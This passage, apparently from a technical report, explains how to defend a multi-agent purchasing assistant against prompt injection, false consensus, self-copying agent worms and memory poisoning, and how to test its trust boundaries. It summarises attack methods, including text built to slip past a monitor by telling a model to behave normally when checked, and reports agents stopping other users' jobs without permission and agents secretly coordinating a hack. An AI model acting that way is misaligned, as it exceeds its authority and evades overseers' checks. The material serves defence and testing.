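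Σ-Mem limits how much each outcome can change a source's score. This prevents one odd result from ruining an honest source's record, but it also means that a serious lie lowers the score only slightly. If γ is 0.99, one lie lowers the score of a source with a long perfect record on a topic from 100η to 98η. A false account number that costs the company $50,000 would count the same as a wrong delivery date. Large or irreversible actions therefore need a direct check regardless of the source's score, and a proven deception should lead to suspension, not just a lower score.

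### False consensus and false memories

An attacker who controls several sources, or can get several honest ones to repeat a claim, doesn't need a record of reliability to be believed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models usually prefer the more credible of two conflicting sources, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse this preference. Prompting wasn't enough to fix this, but training a model to ignore repetition helped.

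Xu and colleagues asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a group of other agents had all argued for a plausible wrong answer. Every model made more mistakes after the group's arguments. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6% when the other agents played roles such as an expert and a doubter who comes to agree.

The researchers also tested whether the false answer persisted after the conversation. They summarized the discussion and later asked the model the same question with only the summary as background. For groups without special roles, GPT-5 gave up 27.4% of its correct answers during the discussion but only 3.0% in the later test. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up 53.3% during the discussion and 49.4% in the later test, so most of the effect persisted when it had only the summary.

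The later results for groups with special roles are less reliable. The paper reports a 39.3% error rate for GPT-5 in these groups, but it also reports that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, which would put the error rate at no more than about 19%. All of these models are older than the best current ones.

Larger groups weren't always more persuasive. In groups with special roles, the effect peaked at six agents and disappeared at nine or more. Xu and colleagues suspect that so much coordinated agreement looked suspicious, which would fit the calculation for ten unanimous sources, but they didn't test that explanation. A simple precaution helped in every kind of group they tried it on. Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and justify any change reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned in an ordinary group from 46.0% to 17.8%.

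### A proposal for auditable belief updates

If an assistant's beliefs exist only in a model's context, an auditor can't easily find out why the assistant started to believe, for example, that a supplier had changed banks. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping important beliefs in a separate record. Each entry contains the belief's strength and uncertainty, the supporting evidence, the source's reliability and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

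A model may propose a change to this record, but the surrounding software decides whether to accept it. The software traces each report to its origin and treats reports that share an origin as dependent. It also looks for signs of pressure, such as urgency or coordinated repetition, and keeps a history of changes so that many small ones can't add up to more than the evidence supports. It can accept a change, reduce it, hold it for checking or reject it.

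This would keep the purchasing company from counting three copies of one email as three confirmations. After a mistake, an auditor could also trace the beliefs that depended on it and correct them, as with memory entries.

The proposed formula for limiting each change is less convincing. The largest permitted change in the strength of a belief is

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the current uncertainty, r is the risk of manipulation and η sets the scale. With η = 1, Q = 0.8 and r = 0, a belief with an uncertainty of 0.1 could change by up to 0.72, but one with an uncertainty of 0.9 could change by only 0.08. This seems backwards, because new evidence should usually matter most when the system knows least.

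Li and colleagues built a prototype called EB-MAS. In their most relevant test, an agent running on GPT-4o mini received updates over four rounds. The attacks included several reports from one origin, repeated persuasion and gradual changes to what a trusted source had said.

| Defence | Unsafe updates accepted | Legitimate updates blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of verified origins | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
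| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| EB-MAS without the checks on dependence and accumulated change | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

Without its checks on dependence and accumulated change, EB-MAS accepted as many unsafe updates as the undefended agent, which means its protection against them depended entirely on those checks. The researchers removed both checks together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. They also designed the attacks around the problems these checks address.

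The other results are less informative about beliefs. In a test of 400 attacks through tools and memory, EB-MAS blocked every attack, but so did a simple list of trusted tools, without blocking any safe ones. In a test of deceptive requests, EB-MAS reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2%, but the test measured the model's answers to single requests, not how it weighs reports over time. Nobody has yet tested the system against forged provenance or a corrupted register of sources, which an attacker would have good reason to try.

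The company could adopt the useful parts without the scoring formulas. If the assistant's memory already records each entry's sources, the software only has to add, for beliefs that might affect a payment, any opposing reports, any direct checks and whether the belief turned out to be true. If the accountant finds that a reported bank change was false, an auditor could see whether the assistant had counted one email three times or ignored a denial.

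## Arranging who may inform, instruct and delegate to whom

Suppose the company splits the purchasing assistant into six agents: an orchestrator, a web reader, an email reader, a negotiator that deals with suppliers' agents, a ledger agent and a payment agent. Each has its own context and tools, so suppliers' emails are no longer in the same context as the payment tool. But the agents still send each other messages, and these can carry a misleading email's content to the payment agent.

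### Four kinds of link

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe communication between agents with a function C(i, j, t), which is 1 if agent i can send messages to agent j at time t and 0 if it can't. The permitted links form a directed graph. This graph can show that the web reader may write to the orchestrator, but not what the orchestrator may do in response. A trust topology therefore needs four kinds of link:

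- An agent that may inform another can send it reports, which the receiver weighs as evidence.
- An agent that may instruct another can give it work, which the receiver does with its own permissions.
- An agent that may delegate to another can lend it some of its permissions for a task.
- An agent that may overrule another can stop or reverse its actions.

Some of the links in the purchasing system might be:

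| Link | May inform about | May instruct | May delegate | May overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant to orchestrator | Payments and invoices | To make or hold a payment | One payment at a time | Any payment |
| Orchestrator to web reader | What the buyer needs | To open and summarise pages | Access to named sites | The reading task |
| Web reader to orchestrator | What the pages contain | No | No | No |
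| Orchestrator to payment agent | The order number | To make a payment that the accountant ordered | That payment only | That payment, until the money leaves |
| Ledger agent to payment agent | The amount and account on file | No | No | A payment that doesn't match the ledger |

The ledger agent can stop a payment but can't order one, so a mistake on its part delays money without sending any.

An auditor has to trace paths that combine different kinds of link, such as informing and instructing. The web reader may only inform the orchestrator, but the orchestrator may instruct the payment agent. A deceptive report can therefore lead the orchestrator to issue an instruction, as Triedman and colleagues' false error messages did.

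### Why trust should not pass along a chain

Even if the orchestrator has good reason to trust the negotiator, and the negotiator has good reason to trust a supplier's agent, the orchestrator doesn't necessarily have good reason to trust the supplier's agent. The orchestrator might trust the negotiator to identify the cheapest offer, while the negotiator trusts the supplier's agent about delivery dates. Neither is a reason to trust the supplier's agent about payment terms.

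A report also becomes less credible as it passes along a chain of agents, because each agent can introduce errors. If each agent passes the report on accurately 90% of the time, it is still accurate after three agents 73% of the time and after six agents 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this semantic drift.

Authority should pass along a chain of agents only when somebody deliberately delegates it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a single compromised subagent can spread an attack through a whole network of agents that trust their peers.

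### Permissions that shrink at each step

When one agent delegates to another, the limits on lending authority to a setup file apply again at each step. If Pₖ is the set of permissions that agent k holds for a request, and Rₖ is the set that the next subtask requires, then

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∩ Rₖ

The chain starts with P₀, the part of the user's authority that the request requires. No later set can contain anything that is not in P₀.

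Suppose the accountant asks for payment of order 118. The accountant may pay any matching invoice, but P₀ covers only one payment of up to $1,240 to the supplier's account on file. The orchestrator lends this permission to the payment agent and lends the ledger agent read access to the order. The web reader gets neither. If a web page later causes the orchestrator to try to pay somebody else, the orchestrator cannot lend permission for that payment because P₀ does not cover it.

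This works only if the payment agent has no standing permission of its own. If it can already pay anyone, an instruction is enough to trigger a payment, and the system has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler.

Software can enforce the shrinking with a chain of keyed hashes, which are short codes that nobody can compute without a key. The payment tool keeps a secret key K and issues a credential to the orchestrator. Each restriction produces a new code from the previous one:

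s₀ = H(K, "accountant, request 5021")

s₁ = H(s₀, "order 118, at most $1,240")

s₂ = H(s₁, "expires at 18:00")

Each holder passes on only the restrictions and the latest code. The payment tool has K, so it can recompute the chain and check every restriction. A holder can use the latest code to add a restriction, but removing one would require an earlier code, which nobody can feasibly work out from a later one. The accountant's identity is part of the first code, so the payment stays tied to the accountant no matter how many agents handle the credential.

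If two subagents each receive a copy of a $5,000 limit, they can spend $10,000 between them, so the payment tool has to count all spending against the original request's limit. The tool also has to check that the request is still open before each payment, because a subagent can keep running after the task is cancelled.

### Chain, hub, mesh and zones

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub design, all messages go through one agent, usually the orchestrator. A full mesh lets every agent write to every other. A zoned design groups agents by trust level and puts software checks on messages between groups.

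Suppose an attacker has taken over the web reader, and each link between agents passes a bad instruction with probability 0.3. In a full mesh of six agents, the instruction can go straight to the payment agent or through any of the other four. Each two-step path works with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Treating the direct path and the two-step paths as independent,

P(mesh) = 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.09)⁴ ≈ 0.52

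P(hub) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The web reader therefore reaches the payment agent about 52% of the time in the mesh and 9% of the time through the hub. Including paths of three or more steps raises the mesh figure to about 62%.

| Design | One-way links for n agents | Links for six agents | Bad instruction reaches payment agent | Single point of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | n − 1 | 5 | 0.24% from the opposite end, 30% from the previous agent | Every agent |
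| Hub | 2(n − 1) | 10 | 9% | The hub |
| Full mesh | n(n − 1) | 30 | 52%, or 62% with longer paths | None |
| Hub with a checked payment zone | 2(n − 1) | 10 | 0.45% if the check misses 5% | The hub and the check |

A long chain looks very safe, but one broken agent stops all the work. A mesh keeps running when an agent fails, but it has far more links to audit. With 20 agents, a full mesh has 380 links and a hub has 38. Every agent in a mesh may have to read messages from all the others, which takes time and computation. A hub avoids most of this reading but can become a bottleneck.

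### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that each link fails independently, which is unlikely if all six agents run on the same model. In the extreme case, a given text passes either every link or none, and the attack succeeds 30% of the time in both the hub and the mesh.

Attackers can also try again with different texts. Ten independent attempts through the hub would succeed at least once about 61% of the time.

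Using 0.3 for every link also underestimates the risk from the hub's own messages. The other agents are supposed to follow the orchestrator's instructions, so if the orchestrator accepts a bad instruction, they will probably carry it out. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents that saw a sign of authority consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's plan. If the payment agent always obeys the orchestrator, the hub design fails 30% of the time instead of 9%.

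An attacker therefore has good reason to target the hub, but the company has only one agent to defend. If it reduces the chance that the web reader fools the orchestrator from 30% to 5%, the payment agent receives the bad instruction at most 5% of the time. The same improvement to the direct link in the mesh would still leave a 35% chance, even without the longer paths.

The hub also has more influence over beliefs. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models agents that partly keep their starting belief and partly move towards their neighbours' beliefs. A simplified version is

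new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × average of neighbours' beliefs

where γ measures stubbornness. Suppose one of six agents is compromised and always reports 1, while the honest agents start at 0 with γ = 0.5. If the compromised agent is the hub, every other agent ends up at 0.5. If it is one of the outer agents, the hub ends up at 0.125 and the other outer agents at about 0.06. In a full mesh, the honest agents end up at about 0.17. But if the honest agents have no stubbornness at all, they all end up at 1 in both designs. Keeping some weight on their own evidence protects them more than a change of topology.

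### Experiments with a faulty agent

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of topologies. Five agents judged the same case, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones, which were always "yes" for men and "no" for women and came with a stereotyped reason. They then counted how many later answers differed from those in a run without the replacements.

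The five models were fairly small, and Qwen3-8B was among the most affected. In the hub design, replacing the central agent's answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' answers. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision, but replacing all four changed it about 13.5% of the time. In the chain, a biased answer from the first agent changed the second agent's answer about 25% of the time. In the full mesh, few answers changed until four of the five agents gave biased answers, and then only 12% of later answers changed.

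The mesh did well here because the agents began with independent answers, saw several honest ones and then took a majority vote. The payment agent in the six-agent example acts on a single instruction, so honest messages can't outvote a dishonest one. A full mesh can therefore be dangerous for ordering actions even if it works well for deciding questions.

Paraphrasing may also make a bad message harder to resist. In a fifth design, the chain's last agent reported back to the first. The first agent's final answer changed 14% of the time when it read the biased text directly, but 28% of the time when another agent had processed the text first. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the explicit stereotype was easier to recognise, though they didn't test this separately.

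Extra paths also help when messages get lost. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 tests that dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Systems with what it calls a flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the advantage came in tests with faults in the final handover of evidence, because the flat workflow had another path to the evidence. Switching to the flat workflow also rescued more failed runs than switching to a different model.

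These results favour having many links for informing and few for instructing. The ledger agent can give the payment agent the amount and account even if the orchestrator's message leaves them out, without being allowed to order payments. A second path for information doesn't help if it draws on the same faulty source as the first.

### Attacks that copy themselves

In an attack called Morris II, researchers first made a malicious message copy itself from one email assistant to another, and later did the same with models that wrote to each other directly. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an automated attack that spreads between different agent frameworks through stored files. The paper found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one, so a link that only lets one agent inform another still needs protection.

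In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that keep running and use messaging services. An infected agent stored the attack in its startup instructions, ran it in every new session and passed it to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, three ways of spreading it and three harmful actions. It worked best through add-on skills, at 82%, and spread across up to five hops. It weakened over longer chains mainly because models reworded the text.

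The number of contacts affects whether such an attack grows. If each infected agent contacts k new agents and infects each with probability p, it infects k × p agents on average. If p is 63%, an agent with two new contacts would infect 1.26 agents on average, so the infection would grow at first. With only one new contact per agent, it would shrink. Removing links between agents lowers k, and limiting what a message can change lowers p.

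OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. The experiments ran on private networks, so they don't show how quickly an attack would spread among real users.

### Shared and separate model calls

A diagram can show separate agents even when one model call makes decisions for all of them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen, where robots had to put food in a fridge. In the standard design, one call to GPT-4o mini read every robot's observations and chose an action for each. The researchers added a false notice to the observations of one robot, Alice. The notice said that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone should break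 them.

With the shared call, the other robot, Bob, attempted the harmful action in 3 of 5 runs, although its own observations contained no such notice. With a separate call for each robot, Bob attempted it in none of 5 runs. Alice still followed the notice, so separating the calls stopped the attack from spreading but didn't make Alice more resistant to it.

These samples are very small. If separate calls made no difference, all three failures would fall in the shared group by chance about 1 time in 12. In an earlier phase, Bob also attempted the harmful action in 5 of 5 runs with a shared call. Including those runs lowers the probability to under 1%, so the difference is probably real. The true failure rate with separate calls could still be as high as 45%.

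The order of the observations also seemed to matter, since putting the notice in Bob's observations, which came after Alice's, never affected Alice. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend placing the least trusted agent last in any shared prompt. This relies on a tendency of one older model, so separate calls are a better basis for a trust partition.

In the separate-call design, the robots still shared a memory and a planner. The planner gave Bob harmful subtasks in 3 of the 5 runs, but Bob ignored them and kept to the user's original request. The researchers then reworded the notice so that breaking the egg seemed to protect the food. The new wording reached the shared memory in all 5 runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in 4. In 1 run, Bob broke the egg after finishing the original task. It would therefore be sensible to send the user's request with each subtask and end the subagent's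 permissions when the task is done.

### When one agent serves each user

The buyer and the accountant could each have their own agent instead of sharing an orchestrator. This separates their instructions and private information, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the agents compete for the same budget.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of separate agents with a single coordinator that received every user's request. It used 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench. In the four environments, researchers' agents shared a computing budget, patients' agents booked appointments at a full clinic, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and programmers' agents competed to get their code into a release. None of the scenarios involved an outside attacker.

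| Environment | Measure | Coordinator, Claude Opus 5 | Team that could communicate, Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

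In the personal-assistant tasks, the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

A designated leader helped most with the computing budget. The leader had no jobs of its own and told the other agents what to prioritise. Teams of every size did better with a leader. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. In the software task, telling every Opus 5 agent the priority order worked about as well as adding a leader.

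Allowing only the leader to place the final order made little difference in the personal-assistant tasks. When the researchers reran failed cases with this rule, the team using Opus 5 met the user's request in 47.4% of them, compared with 45.5% in unchanged reruns. The agent that placed the order had often not yet read the relevant message. Blocking the order until that agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

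Before adding a leader, a designer should find out what the team lacks. A leader can set priorities if nobody else is doing so, but if an agent acts before reading its messages, a software check is more useful.

The teams also needed clearer rules about when agents could overrule others. In the budget tasks, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more total value, so a company that measured only the group's result might reward agents for exceeding their authority.

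Teams with a coordinator generally got better results, but the coordinator reads everyone's requests, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure how this affects confidentiality. In the purchasing system, a leader could see only each request's cost and deadline, while each user's agent kept the rest.

### How senior agents use their subordinates' reports

A hub can protect the payment agent only if it examines the reports it receives. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senior agents in tasks based on scientific peer review, the US Supreme Court and British parliamentary inquiries. The researchers changed one feature of the subordinates' material and measured how the senior agent responded.

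In the court task, one lawyer's argument contained a false statement about the case's history, but the judge also had the correct record. The models repeated the false statement in only 2.9% of rulings. Some models may have memorized the real cases, so the low rate doesn't prove they used the record.

In the peer-review task, three vague reviews opposed the real conference's decision and one detailed review supported it. The senior agents sided with the vague reviews on 48% of papers on average, ranging from 20% to 71% depending on the model. Models that read only the paper also disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only part of the 48%. Reminding the agents of their duties reduced the average to 28%.

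In the parliamentary task, the senior agents had to report witnesses' claims that each came with two limitations, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, they left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of the claims they cited. Human judges disagreed widely about whether a limitation was missing, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact rates.

Adding another senior agent doesn't necessarily provide another check. The peer-review task had two levels, and without the reminder the top agent agreed with the one below it in 933 of 944 decisions. The experiment didn't test agents without a hierarchy, so it can't show that the hierarchy caused these failures. The result is still a reason to give the purchasing system's orchestrator the ledger as well as reports about it. Software should also keep a warning such as "account not yet confirmed" in its own field, where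 a summary can't omit it.

Subagents can also fail as a check because they see too little of the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmful requests from a malicious user. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. When an orchestrator divided the tasks among four specialists, they completed 31%. Each specialist saw only a small step, such as filling in a form, so it had little reason to refuse.

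A different division of work, in which the orchestrator reviewed the result after every action of a single helper, had the opposite effect on browser tasks. The system completed only 3% of the harmful ones. But the same arrangement raised the completion rate for harmful programming tasks from 9.4% to 25.0%. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no single design is always safer.

Passing the original request to subagents could help here too, as it did with the robots, but it exposes more private information. A short statement of the task's purpose and limits may be a reasonable compromise.

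### Proving who sent a message

All these rules fail if the web reader can pass as the orchestrator by starting a message with "From the orchestrator". A name in the text doesn't prove who sent the message, as with the false display name that fooled Ash. Many systems identify users in a similarly unreliable way. *μ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants with several users, notes that tool frameworks accept the agent's own statement of who made a request. The assistant can therefore complete a task correctly but under the wrong person's name.

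Software outside the model should attach the sender's identity to each message. A person's identity can come from the login session. For an agent's message, the software can add a signature made with that agent's private key, as MemLineage does for memory entries. The signature should cover the message, the sender, the intended recipient, the original request and a number that is never used twice. The receiving software checks all of these before the model reads the message. Checking the recipient prevents an attacker from redirecting the message, and checking the number prevents a repeated message, such as a payment order, from being accepted twice.

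If a web page takes over the web reader, the software will correctly sign the web reader's false reports, but the signature lets the receiver apply the web reader's limited permissions to them. Models shouldn't have access to the signing keys, because a hijacked agent could give its key away.

Agents from different companies need a way to identify one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for standard agent IDs and registries. These would help a company trace who was responsible for an action, but the company would still have to decide what each agent may do.

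### Trust zones and unplanned paths

*AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends separating agents into public, internal operational and privileged zones. Network rules control which zones can connect. Each agent also has a list of the identities that may call it, which the software checks on every call. A separate policy controls access to tools, so an agent that gets past the network rules may still be unable to use them.

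In the purchasing system, the web reader, email reader and negotiator would be in the public zone. The orchestrator and ledger agent would be in the internal zone, and the payment agent in the privileged zone. The public agents could send prices and summaries to the orchestrator but couldn't contact the payment agent. The payment agent would accept an order number and a valid credential from the orchestrator, but no free text.

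AWS warns against treating all internal agents as trusted and against relying on network boundaries alone. It also recommends automatic alarms for configuration changes that open new connections between zones. The guidance includes no experimental results. Three zones also can't express everything in the authority table. For example, the buyer's and accountant's agents might both belong in the internal zone but still need different permissions. Nor do zones stop a false price from being sent over a permitted link.

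A company can enforce zones only in its own systems. When agents belong to different organisations, no organisation's controls reach all of them, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The purchasing company can't inspect the supplier's agent or limit who influences it. It can only restrict what that agent's messages can trigger in its own systems.

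The topology also has to include paths nobody meant to create. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how OpenAI agents secretly coordinated a hack of another company in 2026, which showed that agents can communicate over paths their designers hadn't planned. Any place one agent can write to and another can read is a possible link. In the purchasing system, this includes order descriptions, file names, calendar entries, error logs and web pages with comment forms.

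The designer can find many indirect links between agents by listing every agent's read and write permissions and looking for overlaps. Suppose an email-reading agent can save attachments in a folder that a payment agent checks for invoices. The two agents cannot message each other, but a file name can carry an instruction from one to the other. The designer should remove the payment agent's access to the folder or treat everything in it as a message from the email-reading agent.

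## Testing whether the partition holds

An authority table, label checks and a topology specify how the purchasing system should behave. An auditor can test whether it does by rewriting what an untrusted source sends and looking for changes in anything that source isn't authorized to affect. If no rewrite ever causes such a change, the system has a property computer scientists call noninterference.

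### The influence matrix

The auditor starts with a matrix that has a row for each channel and a column for each outcome worth protecting. Each cell records whether the channel may influence the outcome. A payment needs several columns, because a source that may trigger it may still have no say over the account number. Writes to shared state need columns too, since a false entry marked "confirmed" can release a payment weeks later. Part of the matrix for the purchasing assistant might look like this, with two test results filled in:

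| Channel | Whether and when a payment leaves | Account it goes to | Account saved in memory as confirmed | Delivery date shown to the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant's messages | Yes | Yes, after a phone check | Yes, after a phone check | Yes |
| Buyer's messages | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ledger's due dates and bank details | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier email | No (test failed) | No (test passed) | No | Yes |
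| Web reader | No | No | No | Yes |
| Currency converter's description | No | No | No | No |

Supplier email affects payments in one legitimate way, because the accountant reads invoices and then orders payments. A "no" therefore means that the email must not affect payments as long as the users' messages stay the same.

### The input-swap test

For each "no" in the matrix, the auditor can take these steps:

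1. Save the system's complete state, including its memory, ledger and unfinished tasks.
2. Run an ordinary task and log every tool call and every write to shared state.
3. Restore the saved state, change only the text from the low-trust channel, and run the task again.
4. Compare the protected outcomes in the two logs.
5. Repeat both versions, because a model can behave differently on identical inputs.

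Suppose the accountant has told the assistant to pay the invoice for order 118 when it falls due on the 30th. The supplier's email contains only the invoice in one version of the test and also announces a new account number in the other. Both times the assistant pays $1,240 on the 30th to the account on file, so this cell of the matrix passes. The matrix allows the assistant to mention the new number to the accountant.

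Next, the auditor changes what the email says about delivery. The assistant pays on the 12th when the email reports that the goods have shipped, and on the 30th when it reports a delay. The amount and account are correct both times, but the email has changed the payment date, so the cell fails. An auditor who compared only the amounts and account numbers would have missed this implicit flow. The company could fix it by having the payment tool take the date from the ledger.

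The difference won't always be so clear. If the assistant paid early in 6 of 50 runs with one email and in none of 50 with the other, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

Where software outside the model is supposed to block an action, the auditor can test that software without having to fool a real model. A short script that always proposes the forbidden call can replace the model, similar to the simulated obedient model that Zhou and colleagues used. The real model still needs testing for influences that no check covers.

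The cells marked "yes" need tests as well, because a system that ignored all its email would pass every test of a "no" cell in the supplier's row but be useless to the buyer. For example, if a supplier reports a two-week delay, the delivery date should change.

### Why fixed attack lists mislead

An input swap shows only what happens with the texts the auditor tried. Using a published list of attacks, the obvious source of hostile texts, can miss weaknesses because the developers of a defence have usually seen the same list and real attackers can write new attacks.

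Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using twelve published defences. Most were against prompt injection and a few were against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its maker's rules. Three rely on prompts, for example by marking outside text or repeating the user's request after it. Three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter text with a separate classifier, and two use a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

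The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. Their automated attackers generated texts, scored how well each one worked, and revised the best ones over many rounds. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online competition.

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two prompting defences let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. Adapting the attacks raised the success rate against one of the trained models from 2% to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

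MELON, one of the defences with a hidden test, reverses the input swap by running the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text must have caused them. Attackers who didn't know how MELON worked got past it 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when they knew the design, because their search found instructions for the model to behave normally if it was summarising. Auditors should vary their own swap tests to make them harder to evade in this way.

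These rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and let some of them see a filter's confidence score after each attempt. None of the twelve defences enforces permissions outside the model, so the results don't show that label checks fail. A fair test of a label check has to include attackers who adapt to it by looking for a wrong label, a policy that allows too much, or an accountant they can persuade.

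A model that grades outputs can itself be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand. In *AgentDrift*, a collection of about 12,500 synthetic agent runs, Pinjari (2026) found that a language model judge made mistakes on difficult cases in which no hijacking had occurred. A few lines of code can instead check which account received a payment.

### Plant, wait, trigger

If a test ends with the task in which the agent reads the attack, it can't detect a poisoned memory. The auditor can split the test into three stages to look for delayed effects.

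In the first stage, the auditor plants text through a low-trust channel, such as the supplier's page about paying for bulk orders in advance, and checks whether it reached memory and in what form. In the second, the agent does ordinary tasks. In the third, a different user or a scheduled job gives the agent a reason to use the planted text. For example, the accountant asks it to pay whatever is due.

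By then, the original page and the conversation in which the agent read it must be gone. Otherwise the agent could reread the attack, and the test would not measure its memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* describes a test of this kind that has four sessions, two of them harmless, and wipes the conversation history between sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a similar test that starts the trigger session only after confirming that the agent kept the planted rule.

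The auditor also needs a control run with the same tasks and no attack. Without one, the auditor could blame an attack for a change that would have happened anyway. For example, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmless memories from earlier tasks can change an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones.

The chance that a delayed attack succeeds is

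P(success) = P(planted) × P(triggered, if planted)

and measuring the two parts separately shows where a defence works. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, did this with CarryoverBench, which has 101 attacks in 12 personal-assistant scenarios. Of these, 35 act at once, 30 plant a scheduled task that wakes the agent when no user is present, and 36 plant a note in memory. After each planting attempt, the researchers ran five later rounds, each with a fresh agent.

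| Model | Scheduled task planted | Scheduled task triggered, per round | Memory note planted | Memory note triggered, per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 0–3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7–22.2% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 33.3–36.7% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 50.0–56.7% | 47.2% | 30.6–36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70.0–76.7% | 66.7% | 38.9–47.2% |

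All percentages are shares of attempted attacks. Once an attack was in a stored file, most models acted on it most of the time. The researchers tried three defences: a warning in the system prompt, permission for the agent to edit its stored files, and a marker around those files labelling their content untrusted. All three mainly reduced how often attacks got into the files. Agents with permission to edit never removed a suspicious entry in the later rounds.

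GPT-5.4's high trigger rate is based on only four planted attacks, so it is very uncertain. The lack of decline over five rounds is also partly due to the test design, which repeated the same request with the same stored files each round. The researchers acknowledge that this overstates how often a memory note would be triggered in ordinary use.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used more varied tasks in *MemoryDojo* and did find a decline. They built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks, planted one attack in each and tracked its effects in five memory systems. In four systems, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks as the sequence went on. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta keeps some memories permanently in the agent's context.

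They also adapted the attack text to each memory system, which extends the approach of *The Attacker Moves Second* to delayed attacks. The table gives results for the 93 sequences that each stay within one field, such as banking, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent:

| Memory system | Immediate success, original text | Immediate success, adapted text | Any later task affected, original text | Any later task affected, adapted text |
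| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 4.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 24.7% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 19.4% | 45.7% | 71.0% |

Mem0 looked safest against the original text, but Graphiti did better against adapted text. With Mem0, the adapted text was less than half as successful as the original on the first task but more than twice as successful later, so an auditor who stopped after the first task would have wrongly judged the adapted text less dangerous. Graphiti's increase from 24.7% to 30.1% is small enough to be due to chance.

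The amount already in memory also mattered. After Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, attacks on Letta affected no later tasks in 124 runs, but attacks on Memora still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. A company should therefore test on a copy of its real memory rather than an empty one.

### Slow drift and checks of single steps

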